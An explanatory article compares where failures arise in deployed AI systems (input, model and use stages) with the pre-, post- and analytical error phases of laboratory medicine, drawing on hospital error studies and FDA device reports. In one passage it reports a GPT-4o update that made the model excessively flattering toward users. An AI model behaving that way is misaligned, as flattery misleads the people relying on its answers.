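# Where failures in deployed AI systems occur outside the model itself

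## The model, the system around it and the stages of use

An AI model is a trained network made up of parameters and an architecture. The parameters are a large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples, and the architecture is the plan of calculations that uses them to turn an input into an output. A hospital or an office worker almost always uses a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the software, data feeds, instructions, people and procedures that supply the model's inputs and act on its outputs. When an AI system contributes to harm, the fault may lie in the model or elsewhere in the system. For example, a mislabelled file can fail to reach the model, or a correct warning can appear on a screen that nobody is watching.

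Hospital laboratories have studied the same problem in blood testing since the 1990s and found that most errors occur outside the analysing machine. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) places 62 to 68 per cent of errors before the analysis and 13 to 15 per cent in it. Whether AI systems fail in a similar pattern is an empirical question, and the answer affects what regulators should inspect and what developers should test. The answer also depends on how one divides the process and where one draws the model's boundary.

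### Three stages, beside the laboratory's three phases

Laboratory specialists divide the handling of a sample into preanalytical, analytical and postanalytical phases. *Development of a virtual classroom for pre-analytical phase of laboratory medicine* quotes the accreditation standard ISO 15189 as starting the preanalytical phase at the clinician's request and ending it when the examination begins. This phase therefore includes preparing the patient, drawing the blood and transporting the tube. The analytical phase is the measurement. In the postanalytical phase, staff interpret, authorise and communicate the result.

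The use of an AI system divides into three stages along the same lines. The input stage covers everything before the model runs: choosing to use it, collecting and entering data, and retrieving any documents or earlier records. In the model stage, the model computes an output from the input. The use stage covers everything after an output exists: display, interpretation, handoff (passing an output, a warning or a responsibility from one person or system to another), action, reporting and follow-up.

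Different parties control different steps. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes developers, deployers and users. In its example, OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users.

The model's computation can be a small part of the whole process. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide a radiology department's work into nine stages, from ordering an examination to following up with the patient. Image analysis is the seventh. They also found that published research on AI concentrates on image analysis and reporting, with far less on the earlier and administrative stages. The steps with the least evidence therefore include some of those where laboratories found most of their errors.

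### One invented case

The patient and hospital in this case are invented, but the tool resembles products in daily use. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes a real tool, made by the company Aidoc. An emergency department's scanners automatically sent every relevant head scan to the software, which alerted the radiologist's workstation when it detected a possible bleed. Radiologists there switched from reading scans in order of arrival to reading them in order of urgency.

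In the invented hospital, a woman of 60 arrives at night with a headache after a fall. A doctor orders a CT scan of her head. Routing software sends the images, along with a scan from an earlier visit for comparison, to a network trained to detect bleeding inside the skull. The network returns a score, and if it is above a set threshold, the system moves her scan to the top of the radiologist's list and raises an alert. The radiologist confirms the bleed and phones the emergency doctor, who calls a surgeon. When everything works, the surgeon operates within the hour. Each row below describes the same case with one thing changed. In every row, the surgeon operates four hours late and the woman loses the use of her left hand.

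| Stage | Step | Fault in the invented case | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Choosing to use the tool | The hospital enabled the tool for its stroke unit only, so her scan waits in the ordinary queue | A doctor orders the wrong test |
| Input | Collecting data | She moves in the scanner, and the bleed does not show on the blurred images | A nurse draws too little blood |
| Input | Entering data | A technician has renamed the scan type, and the routing software no longer forwards it | Someone puts the wrong label on a tube |
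| Input | Retrieving records | The software attaches another patient's old scan with a similar mark, and the network scores hers as unchanged | A clerk enters the request under the wrong patient |
| Model | Computing the score | The images are good, but the network gives a thin bleed a low score | An antibody in the blood distorts the measurement |
| Model or surroundings | Running the network | The server runs out of memory and returns no score | The analyser malfunctions |
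| Use | Display | The alert opens behind another window | The report lacks the normal range for her age |
| Use | Interpretation | The radiologist takes the alert for another false alarm | A doctor misreads the result |
| Use | Handoff | The radiologist leaves a message for a doctor whose shift has ended | The laboratory phones the wrong ward |
| Use | Action | The emergency doctor reads the message and decides to wait for morning | A doctor postpones treatment |
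| Use | Reporting and follow-up | Staff noticed missing alerts last week and told nobody, so the fault was still there | A doctor overlooks a corrected report |

All eleven scenarios would look much the same to the patient's family, who would learn that the hospital had an AI tool for detecting bleeds and that surgery came four hours late. Distinguishing the scenarios requires the scanner's files, the server logs and the staff's own accounts. Real cases are even harder to classify because, as Hoffmann points out, several mechanisms can act at once. Anyone who must name a single cause then needs a rule for choosing it.

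Faults similar to most of these have been documented. The Mayo Clinic has 17 imaging algorithms of its own, with more than 10,000 runs a week, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes what the clinic's monitoring found. Weekly runs of one algorithm, which maps nerve tracts in the brain, fell to zero after a change to the description of a scan series stopped scans from being routed to it. Another, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing on scans from a new type of scanner because the images were larger and the slices thinner. Specialists then had to do the outlining from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm kept clicking on those of a different algorithm listed beside it.

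How a tool displays its output also seems to matter a good deal. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a review of 38 studies in which tools that reordered the radiologist's list cut turnaround time by 43.7 per cent, against 7.6 per cent for tools that only showed a notification. The comparison covers different products and hospitals, so display may not explain the whole gap.

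Faults in one stage can also cause faults in another. According to *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, stroke-detection tools raise false alarms in up to 20 to 30 per cent of cases in routine use, and clinicians who get many false alarms may stop reacting to true ones. The radiologist in the table who dismisses a correct alert makes an error of interpretation, but the network's earlier false alarms helped cause it.

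### Where the model ends

Whether the server crash counts as a model-stage fault depends on how broadly the model stage is defined. If it includes only the trained network, judged by what it returns for the input it actually received, the crash falls outside it. If it also includes the standing instructions that accompany every request and the serving software and hardware that run the network and deliver its answers, the crash is a model-stage fault. Cook and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their records between a "technical failure", in which a run breaks off without output, and an "algorithmic failure", in which a run completes but gives a result of no diagnostic help.

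Laboratories use the wide boundary. Mrazek and colleagues list instrument malfunction among the sources of analytical error, and *Clinical chemistry laboratory errors at St. Paul's Hospital Millennium Medical College*, a study from Addis Ababa, attributes 16 of its 44 analytical errors to equipment malfunction. A comparison between AI and the laboratory should therefore count serving software in the model stage. Otherwise, the difference in definitions will make the model's share look too small. The boundaries between laboratory phases are not sharp either, since Mrazek and colleagues discuss transcription errors under the analytical phase and the Addis Ababa study places them in the postanalytical phase.

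Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of the narrow boundary in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They count an element as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, because parameters cannot produce an output without it.

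Under this test, training data belongs with the model because it shaped the parameters. If the bleed detector misses thin bleeds because its developers trained it on too few of them, the fault is in the model rather than the input. Documents that software looks up at the time of use and adds to the input belong to the system, so an outdated treatment guideline in a hospital chatbot's document store is a fault of the input stage. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by operating other software, and its tools and memory are also outside the model. The European Commission likewise considers an agent to be typically a system that contains a model, because it usually has an interface.

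Filters that screen inputs or outputs are harder to classify. A filter made of hand-written rules fails the test, but one that is a trained network might pass it. Sun and colleagues say only "in some cases", though elsewhere in the paper they class output filters as parts of the system.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two chatbot failures from spring 2025 that show how the choice of boundary can affect where a fault is placed. In both cases, users saw only that the chatbot had started to behave oddly. In April, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. This fault lies in the model under either boundary. In May, xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after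 somebody had altered its system prompt, the standing text that the developer supplies with every conversation. This fault lies outside the model under the narrow boundary and inside it under the wide one.

Companies do not use the terms "model" and "system" consistently. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, whereas Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product. Courts have also had to distinguish between the two. In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model because the system's components had elicited the output.

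### Harm, incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws and standards borrow, distinguishes incidents from hazards in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An incident, in the definition Ezell and colleagues reproduce, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Harm covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

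A near miss is an event in which harm almost followed and something prevented it. In the invented case, a second radiologist might happen to open the scan early. That would be a hazard under the OECD's wording, but the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection with more than 1,200 entries by late 2025, includes near misses among its incidents. This broader meaning of "incident" is more useful for studying causes because a near miss and an accident can begin with the same fault. "Hazard" can then mean a fault that did no harm but could have in other circumstances, such as a server that cannot process large images on a night when no large images arrive.

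How close the link between AI and harm must be is also open to dispute. Hoffmann requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, and traces it along a "chain of harm" that starts at deployment. A low score for a real bleed easily meets that condition. A hospital's decision to enable the tool for only one unit is a doubtful case because the system did nothing with the woman's scan, but the OECD's definition could still cover it because it includes the word "indirectly". Some damage falls outside every such definition. Hoffmann mentions the effect of overreliance on AI in education, which rarely shows up as a discrete event that anyone could record.

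### Whether safety can belong to a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe, because it lacks information needed to recognise misuse. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email is ordinary, such as a notice that a project has an urgent deadline. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model drafting the text never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Defences therefore belong mainly downstream, in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

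*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the point from misuse to accidents. It argues that safety is a property only of the whole system of people and machinery in a context of use, and that a performance figure for one component cannot establish it. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its environment is also hard to define precisely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, bias and several other failures. They grant exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any setting. They also say that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. Their conclusion doesn't establish where failures begin. A network that misses thin bleeds may do great harm in an emergency department and none in a research archive, but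 the flaw is in the network in both settings.

Cullen O'Keefe replied within weeks, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The better reason for considering the model is that some behaviours stay with it wherever it is used. Ezell and colleagues observe that training problems, which stay the same across settings, can cause entire classes of incidents, and they give the flattering GPT-4o as their example. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts.

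A weakness in a medical model also reaches every hospital that installs it, however good the hospital's screens and telephones are. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites an evaluation across several centres in which stroke software detected over 87.3 per cent of blockages in the first segment of a main brain artery but only 69.2 per cent of those in the next segment. The change to a scan description at the Mayo Clinic, by contrast, stopped one algorithm at one institution. A tally of faults would count each problem once, even though the software's weakness can affect many hospitals.

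## How laboratory medicine found where its errors arise

Mrazek and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern of laboratory errors "incontrovertible". They report that 62 to 68 per cent of errors occur before the analysis, but that range comes from two studies of a single laboratory in Padua, Italy, where researchers confirmed 349 errors in all. Later studies in other hospitals mostly also found that errors before the analysis were the most common, though they may not be the most harmful. Critics have argued since 2007 that the Padua method would miss many errors made by the analysing machines.

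### The two Padua studies

Both studies took place in the "stat" section of Padua's university hospital, which handles urgent tests. *Mistakes in a stat laboratory* (Plebani and Carraro, 1997) monitored the internal medicine, nephrology, surgery and intensive care departments for three months. It defined a mistake as any defect between ordering a test and reporting its result. *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Carraro and Plebani, 2007) repeated the study in 2006 with the same design and departments.

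Doctors and nurses on the wards paid particular attention to every test result and noted any they doubted, with the clinical details. Each of them had a special notebook for this, according to *A study of error rates in laboratory medicine* (2007), a summary of the second study. A laboratory physician visited the departments every day and investigated each doubtful result. In 2006 the staff noted 393 doubtful results, and the physician confirmed 160 as laboratory errors. The daily check removed false alarms, which made up 59 per cent of the notes, but it could not find errors in results that nobody on the ward had doubted.

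Dividing the errors in each phase by the number of analyses (40,490 in 1996 and 51,746 in 2006) gives rates that can be compared between the two studies. The percentage shares alone do not show what changed.

| Phase | Errors in 1996 | Per million analyses | Errors in 2006 | Per million analyses | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preanalytical | 129 (68.2%) | 3,186 | 99 (61.9%) | 1,913 | −40% |
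| Analytical | 25 (13.3%) | 617 | 24 (15.0%) | 464 | −25% |
| Postanalytical | 35 (18.5%) | 864 | 37 (23.1%) | 715 | −17% |
| All | 189 | 4,668 | 160 | 3,092 | −34% |

*The detection and prevention of errors in laboratory medicine* (Plebani, 2010) gives almost identical rates but lists the analytical rate for 2006 as 646. This is probably a misprint for 464, since only 464 fits the total.

The rate of analytical errors fell by a quarter, but their share of all errors rose from 13.3 to 15 per cent because preanalytical errors fell faster. A reader who saw only the shares might think that the analysis had got worse. The two studies found 25 and 24 analytical errors, so the fall in the analytical rate could be due to chance, and only the preanalytical fall is clearly too large for that.

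Much of the fall in preanalytical errors seems to have come from correcting one practice, drawing blood through or near an infusion line, which contaminates the sample with fluid from the drip. Mrazek and colleagues report that these samples fell from 20.6 to 1.9 per cent, and that Carraro and Plebani credited corrective action. If these percentages are shares of all errors, they correspond to 39 errors in 1996 and 3 in 2006, or 963 and 58 per million analyses. This drop would account for more than half of the total improvement over the ten years.

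The researchers apparently counted affected test results rather than individual mistakes. In 2006, staff misidentified three patients, which affected 14 tests. Mrazek and colleagues put identification at about 9 per cent of the errors, which matches 14 out of 160 but not 3 out of 160. One misidentified patient could therefore count as several errors, depending on how many tests the doctor had ordered.

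In the 1996 data, 74 per cent of the mistakes had no effect on the patient's outcome. Others led to further unnecessary tests in 37 patients (19 per cent) and to inappropriate care or an inappropriate change of treatment in 12 (6.4 per cent). Across the two studies, the consequences included needless transfusions, admissions to critical care and changes to the doses of heparin, which prevents clotting, and digoxin, a heart drug.

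### Fifty years of work on the analysis

By the time of the first Padua study, laboratories had spent half a century reducing analytical error. Plebani's 2010 review shows published rates falling from 162,116 errors per million tests in a 1947 paper by Belk and Sunderman to 447 in a 1997 paper by Witte and colleagues, or from about one test in six to one in 2,200. Plebani attributes the fall to automation, better instruments, standardised methods, better-trained staff and two kinds of checking. In internal quality control, laboratory staff test a sample of known content alongside the patients' samples and investigate if the reading falls outside set limits. In external quality assessment, an outside organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results.

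Both kinds of checking rely on a sample whose correct result is known or can be established. This is fairly easy to arrange for an analyser but much harder for a nurse labelling tubes at a bedside or a doctor deciding which test to order, which may partly explain why the analysis improved first.

The analytical share in Padua is therefore small partly because of this success. If the preanalytical and postanalytical rates had been the same as in 1996, a combined 4,050 per million, but the analytical rate had stayed at its 1947 level, analytical errors would have made up 98 per cent of the total. The calculation is crude, because the 1947 figure came from other laboratories and a different way of finding errors. But it fits the account by van Moll, Egberts and colleagues (2023), who write in *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* that most errors in the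 1980s were analytical and that preanalytical errors overtook them within about 20 years.

Part of that shift may also reflect where researchers looked. Plebani notes that early researchers studied the analytical phase almost exclusively, because it was the core of the laboratory's work and its staff controlled it. Papers that drew attention to the steps before and after it appeared between 1989 and 2007.

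The laboratory's percentages are a poor starting assumption for AI systems because they describe a process whose central step had already improved several hundredfold. An AI system with equally careless data entry and equally poor handoffs, but a less reliable model, would have a much larger share of its faults in the model stage.

### Which errors do the most harm

Counting errors gives a sample that has to be redrawn the same weight as a wrong diagnosis. Van Moll and colleagues looked at both frequency and harm, using voluntary incident reports from the University Medical Center Utrecht, a Dutch teaching hospital with 1,024 beds. Staff filed 11,827 reports of all kinds in 2017 and 2018, of which 949 concerned diagnostic testing. The researchers read the first 600 of these and kept the 327 about the laboratory testing process. They assigned each report to one of 36 steps in that process,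 recorded only the most prominent cause, and graded the harm to the patient.

The table combines the two highest grades of harm. "Major" harm includes starting a wrong treatment because of a wrong result, and "disastrous" harm means death, permanent disability or a nearly life-threatening event. The risks and their 95 per cent confidence intervals are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Phase | Reports | Major or disastrous harm | Risk per reported error | Share of the 25 severe cases |
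|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preanalytical | 252 (77.1%) | 10 | 4.0% (2 to 7) | 40% |
| Analytical | 44 (13.5%) | 8 | 18.2% (10 to 32) | 32% |
| Postanalytical | 26 (8.0%) | 7 | 26.9% (14 to 46) | 28% |

Five other reports fitted no phase, and none involved severe harm. Individually, preanalytical errors were the least likely to cause severe harm. The paper's abstract could easily make them look the most dangerous, because readers could mistake the figures in the last column for the risk of harm in each phase.

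Counting only the severe cases raises the analytical share from 13.5 to 32 per cent. Errors outside the analysis still account for 17 of these 25 cases, so the laboratory's main finding holds, but by a smaller majority. Of the four disastrous cases, three were analytical and one was postanalytical.

Van Moll and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of error affects the test. A preanalytical error often stops or delays it, as when a tube goes missing and somebody has to draw the blood again. An analytical error can produce a wrong result that looks valid. In one of their cases, a baby's lipase was measured at 858, compared with 51 the day before. Lipase is an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, so doctors suspected pancreatitis and began giving the baby extra fluids. An ultrasound showed nothing wrong. When the laboratory analysed the original sample again, the value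 was 28.

Errors made after the analysis have even fewer chances of being caught before somebody acts on them. Plebani describes what he calls the worst laboratory error in Italy, in which somebody copied a result incorrectly into a report and three transplant patients contracted HIV.

Possible differences in reporting, as well as the small numbers, make the Utrecht percentages uncertain. The hospital trains its laboratory staff to report every incident, and they filed 113 of the 327 reports. If doctors and nurses report mainly the errors that hurt somebody, the risk per reported error will be too high for the phases that depend on their reports. Van Moll and colleagues see no reason to think that diagnostic errors are more or less underreported than others, but they cannot test this with their data.

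Their summary of an earlier study partly supports the ranking. Among 12,278 laboratory events in British Columbia, postanalytical ones also carried the highest risk of severe harm. However, only 0.44 per cent of all the British Columbia events caused severe harm, compared with 7.6 per cent in Utrecht. A gap this wide suggests that the two groups defined severe harm differently or received different kinds of report. The order of the phases is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

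Errors within the same phase also vary widely in severity. *New insights in preanalytical quality*, by Plebani, Scott and colleagues, includes an estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of identification errors seriously harm a patient, although such errors affect at most 0.1 per cent of samples. The corresponding figure for all preanalytical errors in Utrecht was 4 per cent. A hospital that wanted to prevent harm would do better to start with mislabelled tubes than with the whole preanalytical phase.

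Actual harm also depends on luck. Plebani's review reports a study in which each of 658 errors received two scores on a five-point scale, one for actual harm and one for the worst harm that could have occurred. Three quarters received the lowest score for actual harm, but 67.9 per cent received the highest score for potential harm. Most of these errors were hazards, in the terms used for AI.

### Newer hospital series

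More recent studies also find that most errors occur before the analysis, but their other figures differ widely. *Analysis and actions after laboratory errors in a Chinese university hospital* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined errors at a women and children's hospital in Chengdu from March 2016 to April 2023. Excluding transfusion, it covered 51 cases: 26 preanalytical (51 per cent), 2 analytical (4 per cent) and 9 postanalytical (18 per cent). Another seven were faults in the laboratory's information system, which the study classed separately. Four concerned premises and supplies, including a patient who fainted from the heat while waiting to give blood, and three did not clearly fit any category.

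The preanalytical share rises from 51 to 70 per cent if errors that don't belong to a phase are excluded. The difference comes entirely from what counts as a laboratory error. Errors in the laboratory's information system are hard to classify, as are errors in the software that serves an AI model. Guo and colleagues classified a failure to register a specimen as a preanalytical error if a person was responsible and as an information-system error if the software was.

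The two analytical errors involved a reagent and a piece of equipment, and both delayed reports. In seven years of testing, the hospital recorded no case in which a substance in the blood distorted a measurement. Such cases probably did occur, but either nobody recognised them or nobody thought of them as incidents to report.

How errors came to light also varied with who was at fault. The laboratory's own reviews found 28 of the 30 errors that Guo and colleagues attributed to people or services outside it, but only four of the ten that were the laboratory's alone. Complaints by clinicians or patients revealed five of those ten. The numbers are small, but the laboratory's staff seem to have found other people's errors more readily than their own.

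*Evaluation of pre-analytical errors using six sigma metrics* covers a larger series of 162,974 samples from 2019, using computer records from an Indian tertiary hospital. Of the 1,144 samples with errors, 978 had preanalytical errors (85.5 per cent), 150 analytical (13.1 per cent) and 16 postanalytical (1.4 per cent). The hospital's software traced each sample from the doctor's order onwards, so it recorded clotted or damaged blood very well. It would not normally record that a doctor had misread a result, which probably explains much of the tiny postanalytical share.

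### What doctors and nurses can notice

Doctors notice when a result never arrives, but they usually have no way to tell that a potassium value is 10 per cent too high. In *Pre-, Post- & Analytical Errors*, Plaut, Westgard and Westgard put lost samples and misdirected reports in a category called "This Error Makes the Doctors Angry". An instrument with a steady bias doesn't draw such complaints, because the doctor sees only the number.

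James Westgard, an emeritus professor of pathology, applied this objection to the Padua studies in Westgard QC's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007). If an instrument drifted outside its control limits, Carraro and Plebani would count an error only if somebody on a ward doubted a result. If laboratory staff caught a mislabelled tube before testing it, the wards might never hear of it, and that error might not count either. Westgard's company sells quality-control tools and training, so he has a commercial interest in the analytical phase, but his point follows from the studies' design.

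Westgard compared Padua with a study in Galveston, Texas, that reviewed six months of the laboratory's quality records and found 196 errors, 86 per cent of them preanalytical and none analytical. He doubted that a laboratory could run for half a year without a single test going out of control. If its staff detected no such event, he thought, one should ask whether their quality control was good enough to detect medically important errors.

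One of his arguments about harm is less convincing. He reads the 2006 study as showing that 24 of the 46 errors that led to inappropriate care were analytical. The study had only 24 analytical errors, so all of them would need to have led to inappropriate care. Plebani's later review also gives a lower figure for errors that affected care, 39 (24.4 per cent of 160). The Utrecht counts are better evidence that analytical errors are unusually harmful.

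Other data suggest how much analytical error the wards may be missing. The sigma scale, which engineers use to grade manufacturing, scores a process by how many standard deviations fit between its average and the acceptable limit. Mrazek and colleagues equate three sigma with 66,800 defects per million and four sigma with 6,200. Plebani cites estimates by Westgard that put common chemistry and clotting tests at three to four sigma at best. Even four sigma implies about 14 times as many defects as the 447 per million at the end of Plebani's historical series. Plebani sees no contradiction, since analytical quality can have improved enormously and still be unsatisfactory. But the gap would also make sense if most results outside the acceptable limits go unnoticed.

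Sten Westgard looked for direct comparisons of preanalytical and analytical error rates. In *Errors in our thoughts on Laboratory Error Rates*, he cites records from five laboratories in Trento, Italy, which failed 29 of 2,519 external quality tests (1.15 per cent), while only 0.02 per cent of their samples had clotted. Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells in a sample, was the only preanalytical fault about as common as these failures, or more common. In *Sigma-metrics of Lab Processes, 2012*, he converted Padua's 2011 figures to the sigma scale, on which a higher score means fewer errors. Preanalytical steps averaged about 4.6 and analytical steps 3.3.

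These comparisons are weaker than they look. A failed external test signals a possible problem with a method, not one patient's wrong result. Several of the analytical figures from Padua, such as the share of tests with no internal quality control, measure whether staff carried out a check at all. The number of wrong results that went out when checks were missed is unknown.

James Westgard points out that one calibration error can spoil every result in a run, while a haemolysed specimen affects only its own results. Counting causes would therefore understate the effect of calibration errors relative to that of haemolysed specimens. Westgard also attributes all the postanalytical errors in Padua in 2006 (37, calculated from the reported percentages) to a single problem with the laboratory's information system. If Carraro and Plebani had counted causes instead of affected results, their study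 would have shown almost no postanalytical errors.

Ward staff are also poorly placed to notice their own errors. A nurse looking for doubtful results will not write down that a doctor ordered the wrong test, or that a correct result went unread. The Padua definition covered errors only up to the reporting of the result. In Utrecht, where the definition included interpretation, only one of the 327 reports concerned a clinician misinterpreting a result, and two concerned results that a clinician did not read.

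Researchers who looked for such errors directly found many more. Plebani cites a study in which doctors failed to tell outpatients about a clinically significant abnormal result, or to record that they had done so, in 7.1 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 0 to 26 per cent between practices. He also cites reviews in which failure to order an appropriate test contributed to 55 per cent of missed or delayed diagnoses in outpatient care. Mrazek and colleagues report a meta-analysis that put the average rate of unnecessary testing at 20.6 per cent. None of these figures has the same denominator as Padua's 0.3 per cent of analyses, but they are so much larger that errors at the beginning and end of the process must be undercounted in Padua too.

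Before the second Padua study began, *Errors in laboratory medicine* (Bonini, Plebani and colleagues, 2002) had reviewed eight years of literature and found that researchers who carefully analysed the whole process discovered substantially more errors than those who relied on complaints or reports of near accidents. Plebani's later review cites rates from one error in every 214 results to one in every 8,300. Padua's 1996 rate was at the high end, which suggests that asking ward staff to look for errors works much better than waiting for them to complain.

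The analytical share varied less, from 13 to 32 per cent across the studies that Bonini and colleagues reviewed. This is fairly good evidence that analytical errors are a minority of the errors people find. It does not establish their share of all errors, because different studies can miss the same ones. A biased instrument, for example, goes unnoticed by both a ward nurse in Padua and someone filing an incident report in Utrecht.

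An AI model can fail in the same inconspicuous way. If it gives a low score to a scan with a real bleed, the result looks like that of a healthy brain, whereas somebody may notice if a scan never reaches the software. Any count that relies on users to report faults will therefore probably understate the model's share of failures, and it will also miss cases in which users misread a correct output.

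### Quality indicators, and whether they helped

Laboratories responded by measuring the steps around the analysis. A quality indicator, such as the percentage of samples that arrive clotted or of urgent results reported on time, measures how well one step meets a preset criterion. The international federation of clinical chemists set up a working group on laboratory errors and patient safety in 2008, according to *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia*. Plebani describes the group's first list of 25 indicators, which drew on proposals from 26 laboratories. Sixteen of the indicators were for the preanalytical phase, three for the analytical phase and six for the postanalytical phase.

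Indicators have since become part of accreditation. *Use of external quality assessment in extra-analytical phases in clinical laboratories*, a report on a Spanish survey, notes that the 2023 version of the ISO 15189 standard requires them throughout the testing process. The Spanish society of laboratory medicine also runs a scheme in which laboratories compare their preanalytical figures.

Mrazek and colleagues cite a survey of European laboratories in which most recorded their preanalytical errors. About a third of the laboratories that did so never evaluated the data, and about a quarter of those that evaluated it took no action when the results were poor. On these figures, only about half of the laboratories that kept records both evaluated them and acted on poor results.

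Staff sometimes got good results by targeting a particular fault, as with the drop in infusion-contaminated samples in Padua. James Westgard describes a project at the University of Kansas that cut the rate of errors in labelling and collecting specimens from 0.19 to 0.024 per cent. Also in Padua, Sciacovelli, Aita and colleagues (2014) judged in *Quality indicators in laboratory medicine* that training and written guidance had reduced errors in entering requests and the number of unsuitable samples.

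The evidence from Chengdu is more doubtful. Guo and colleagues credit better software, training and simpler procedures with a significant reduction in errors. Their yearly totals, including transfusion errors, fell from 21 in 2016 to 6 in 2019, rose to 22 in 2020 and fell to 5 in 2022. Since the cases came from incident reports, a low total may mean fewer errors or only fewer reports.

New equipment can also bring new errors. Between the two Padua studies, better information systems reduced mistakes in copying results and identifying wards. Plebani reports that other kinds of error appeared in both the preanalytical and postanalytical phases, particularly from the way staff used the new computer procedures.

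The most direct test of indicators as a general method also comes from Padua, where Sciacovelli, Sonntag and colleagues followed 38 indicators from 2009 to 2011 (*Monitoring quality indicators in laboratory medicine does not automatically result in quality improvement*). Some improved and others did not. They concluded that processes under the laboratory's own control had improved much more than those that required close cooperation with the teams caring for patients. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, from Croatia, describes the same difficulty with reporting critical results, where success depends on people outside the laboratory.

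James Westgard had run into this obstacle almost 20 years before he wrote about the Padua studies. His team had got nurses to help reduce specimen errors, but found it very difficult to keep them interested once the project reached the monitoring stage, because the nurses had more pressing work. He then proposed that laboratory staff regularly spend time on the wards to sort out problems with testing. The programme never started, because the laboratory worried about the cost and the nursing administrators did not think it important.

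## Safety reports on medical devices that use machine learning

The nearest equivalent in AI to the laboratories' error records is MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reports about medical devices. In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney published the first systematic study of its reports on devices that use machine learning. They traced 82 per cent of the events to data capture and 11 per cent to faults inside the device. This split is similar to the laboratories', but most of the 82 per cent were breakdowns in one model of breast X-ray machine. Among the events in which the device did capture data, the machine-learning model accounts for about as many as its inputs do.

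### Who has to report, and what

MAUDE stands for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes must report by law, while patients and individual clinicians can report voluntarily. The table combines FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* with the text of the regulation in LegalFix's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*. Each deadline is counted from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

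| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
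| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

User error can be a factor in a reportable event, but the event must still involve a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. Manufacturers therefore have to report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, while no one has to report a harmless user error if the device was working properly. Comparisons of device faults with user errors that rely on these reports may therefore undercount user errors.

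Manufacturers do not always meet the 30-day deadline for reporting adverse events. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of more than four million reports on all kinds of device from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 per cent of them on time and 13.6 per cent late; the rest had missing or invalid data. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* reports that late reports were more common for high-risk devices (22.4 per cent) than for low-risk ones (6.9 per cent).

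A researcher who wants only the reports about AI has to work out which devices use it. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, found that most regulators' databases do not label AI devices. The FDA keeps a separate list compiled by hand, but Ong and colleagues found its criteria unclear and doubted whether some devices belonged on it.

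### How the Macquarie researchers sorted 266 events

The Macquarie researchers started with seven published articles and a radiology register, which together named 508 different devices. They searched MAUDE for reports on these devices from January 2015 to October 2021. They kept a device only if its approval documents or maker's marketing described machine learning, which left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, user facilities 11 and volunteers 14.

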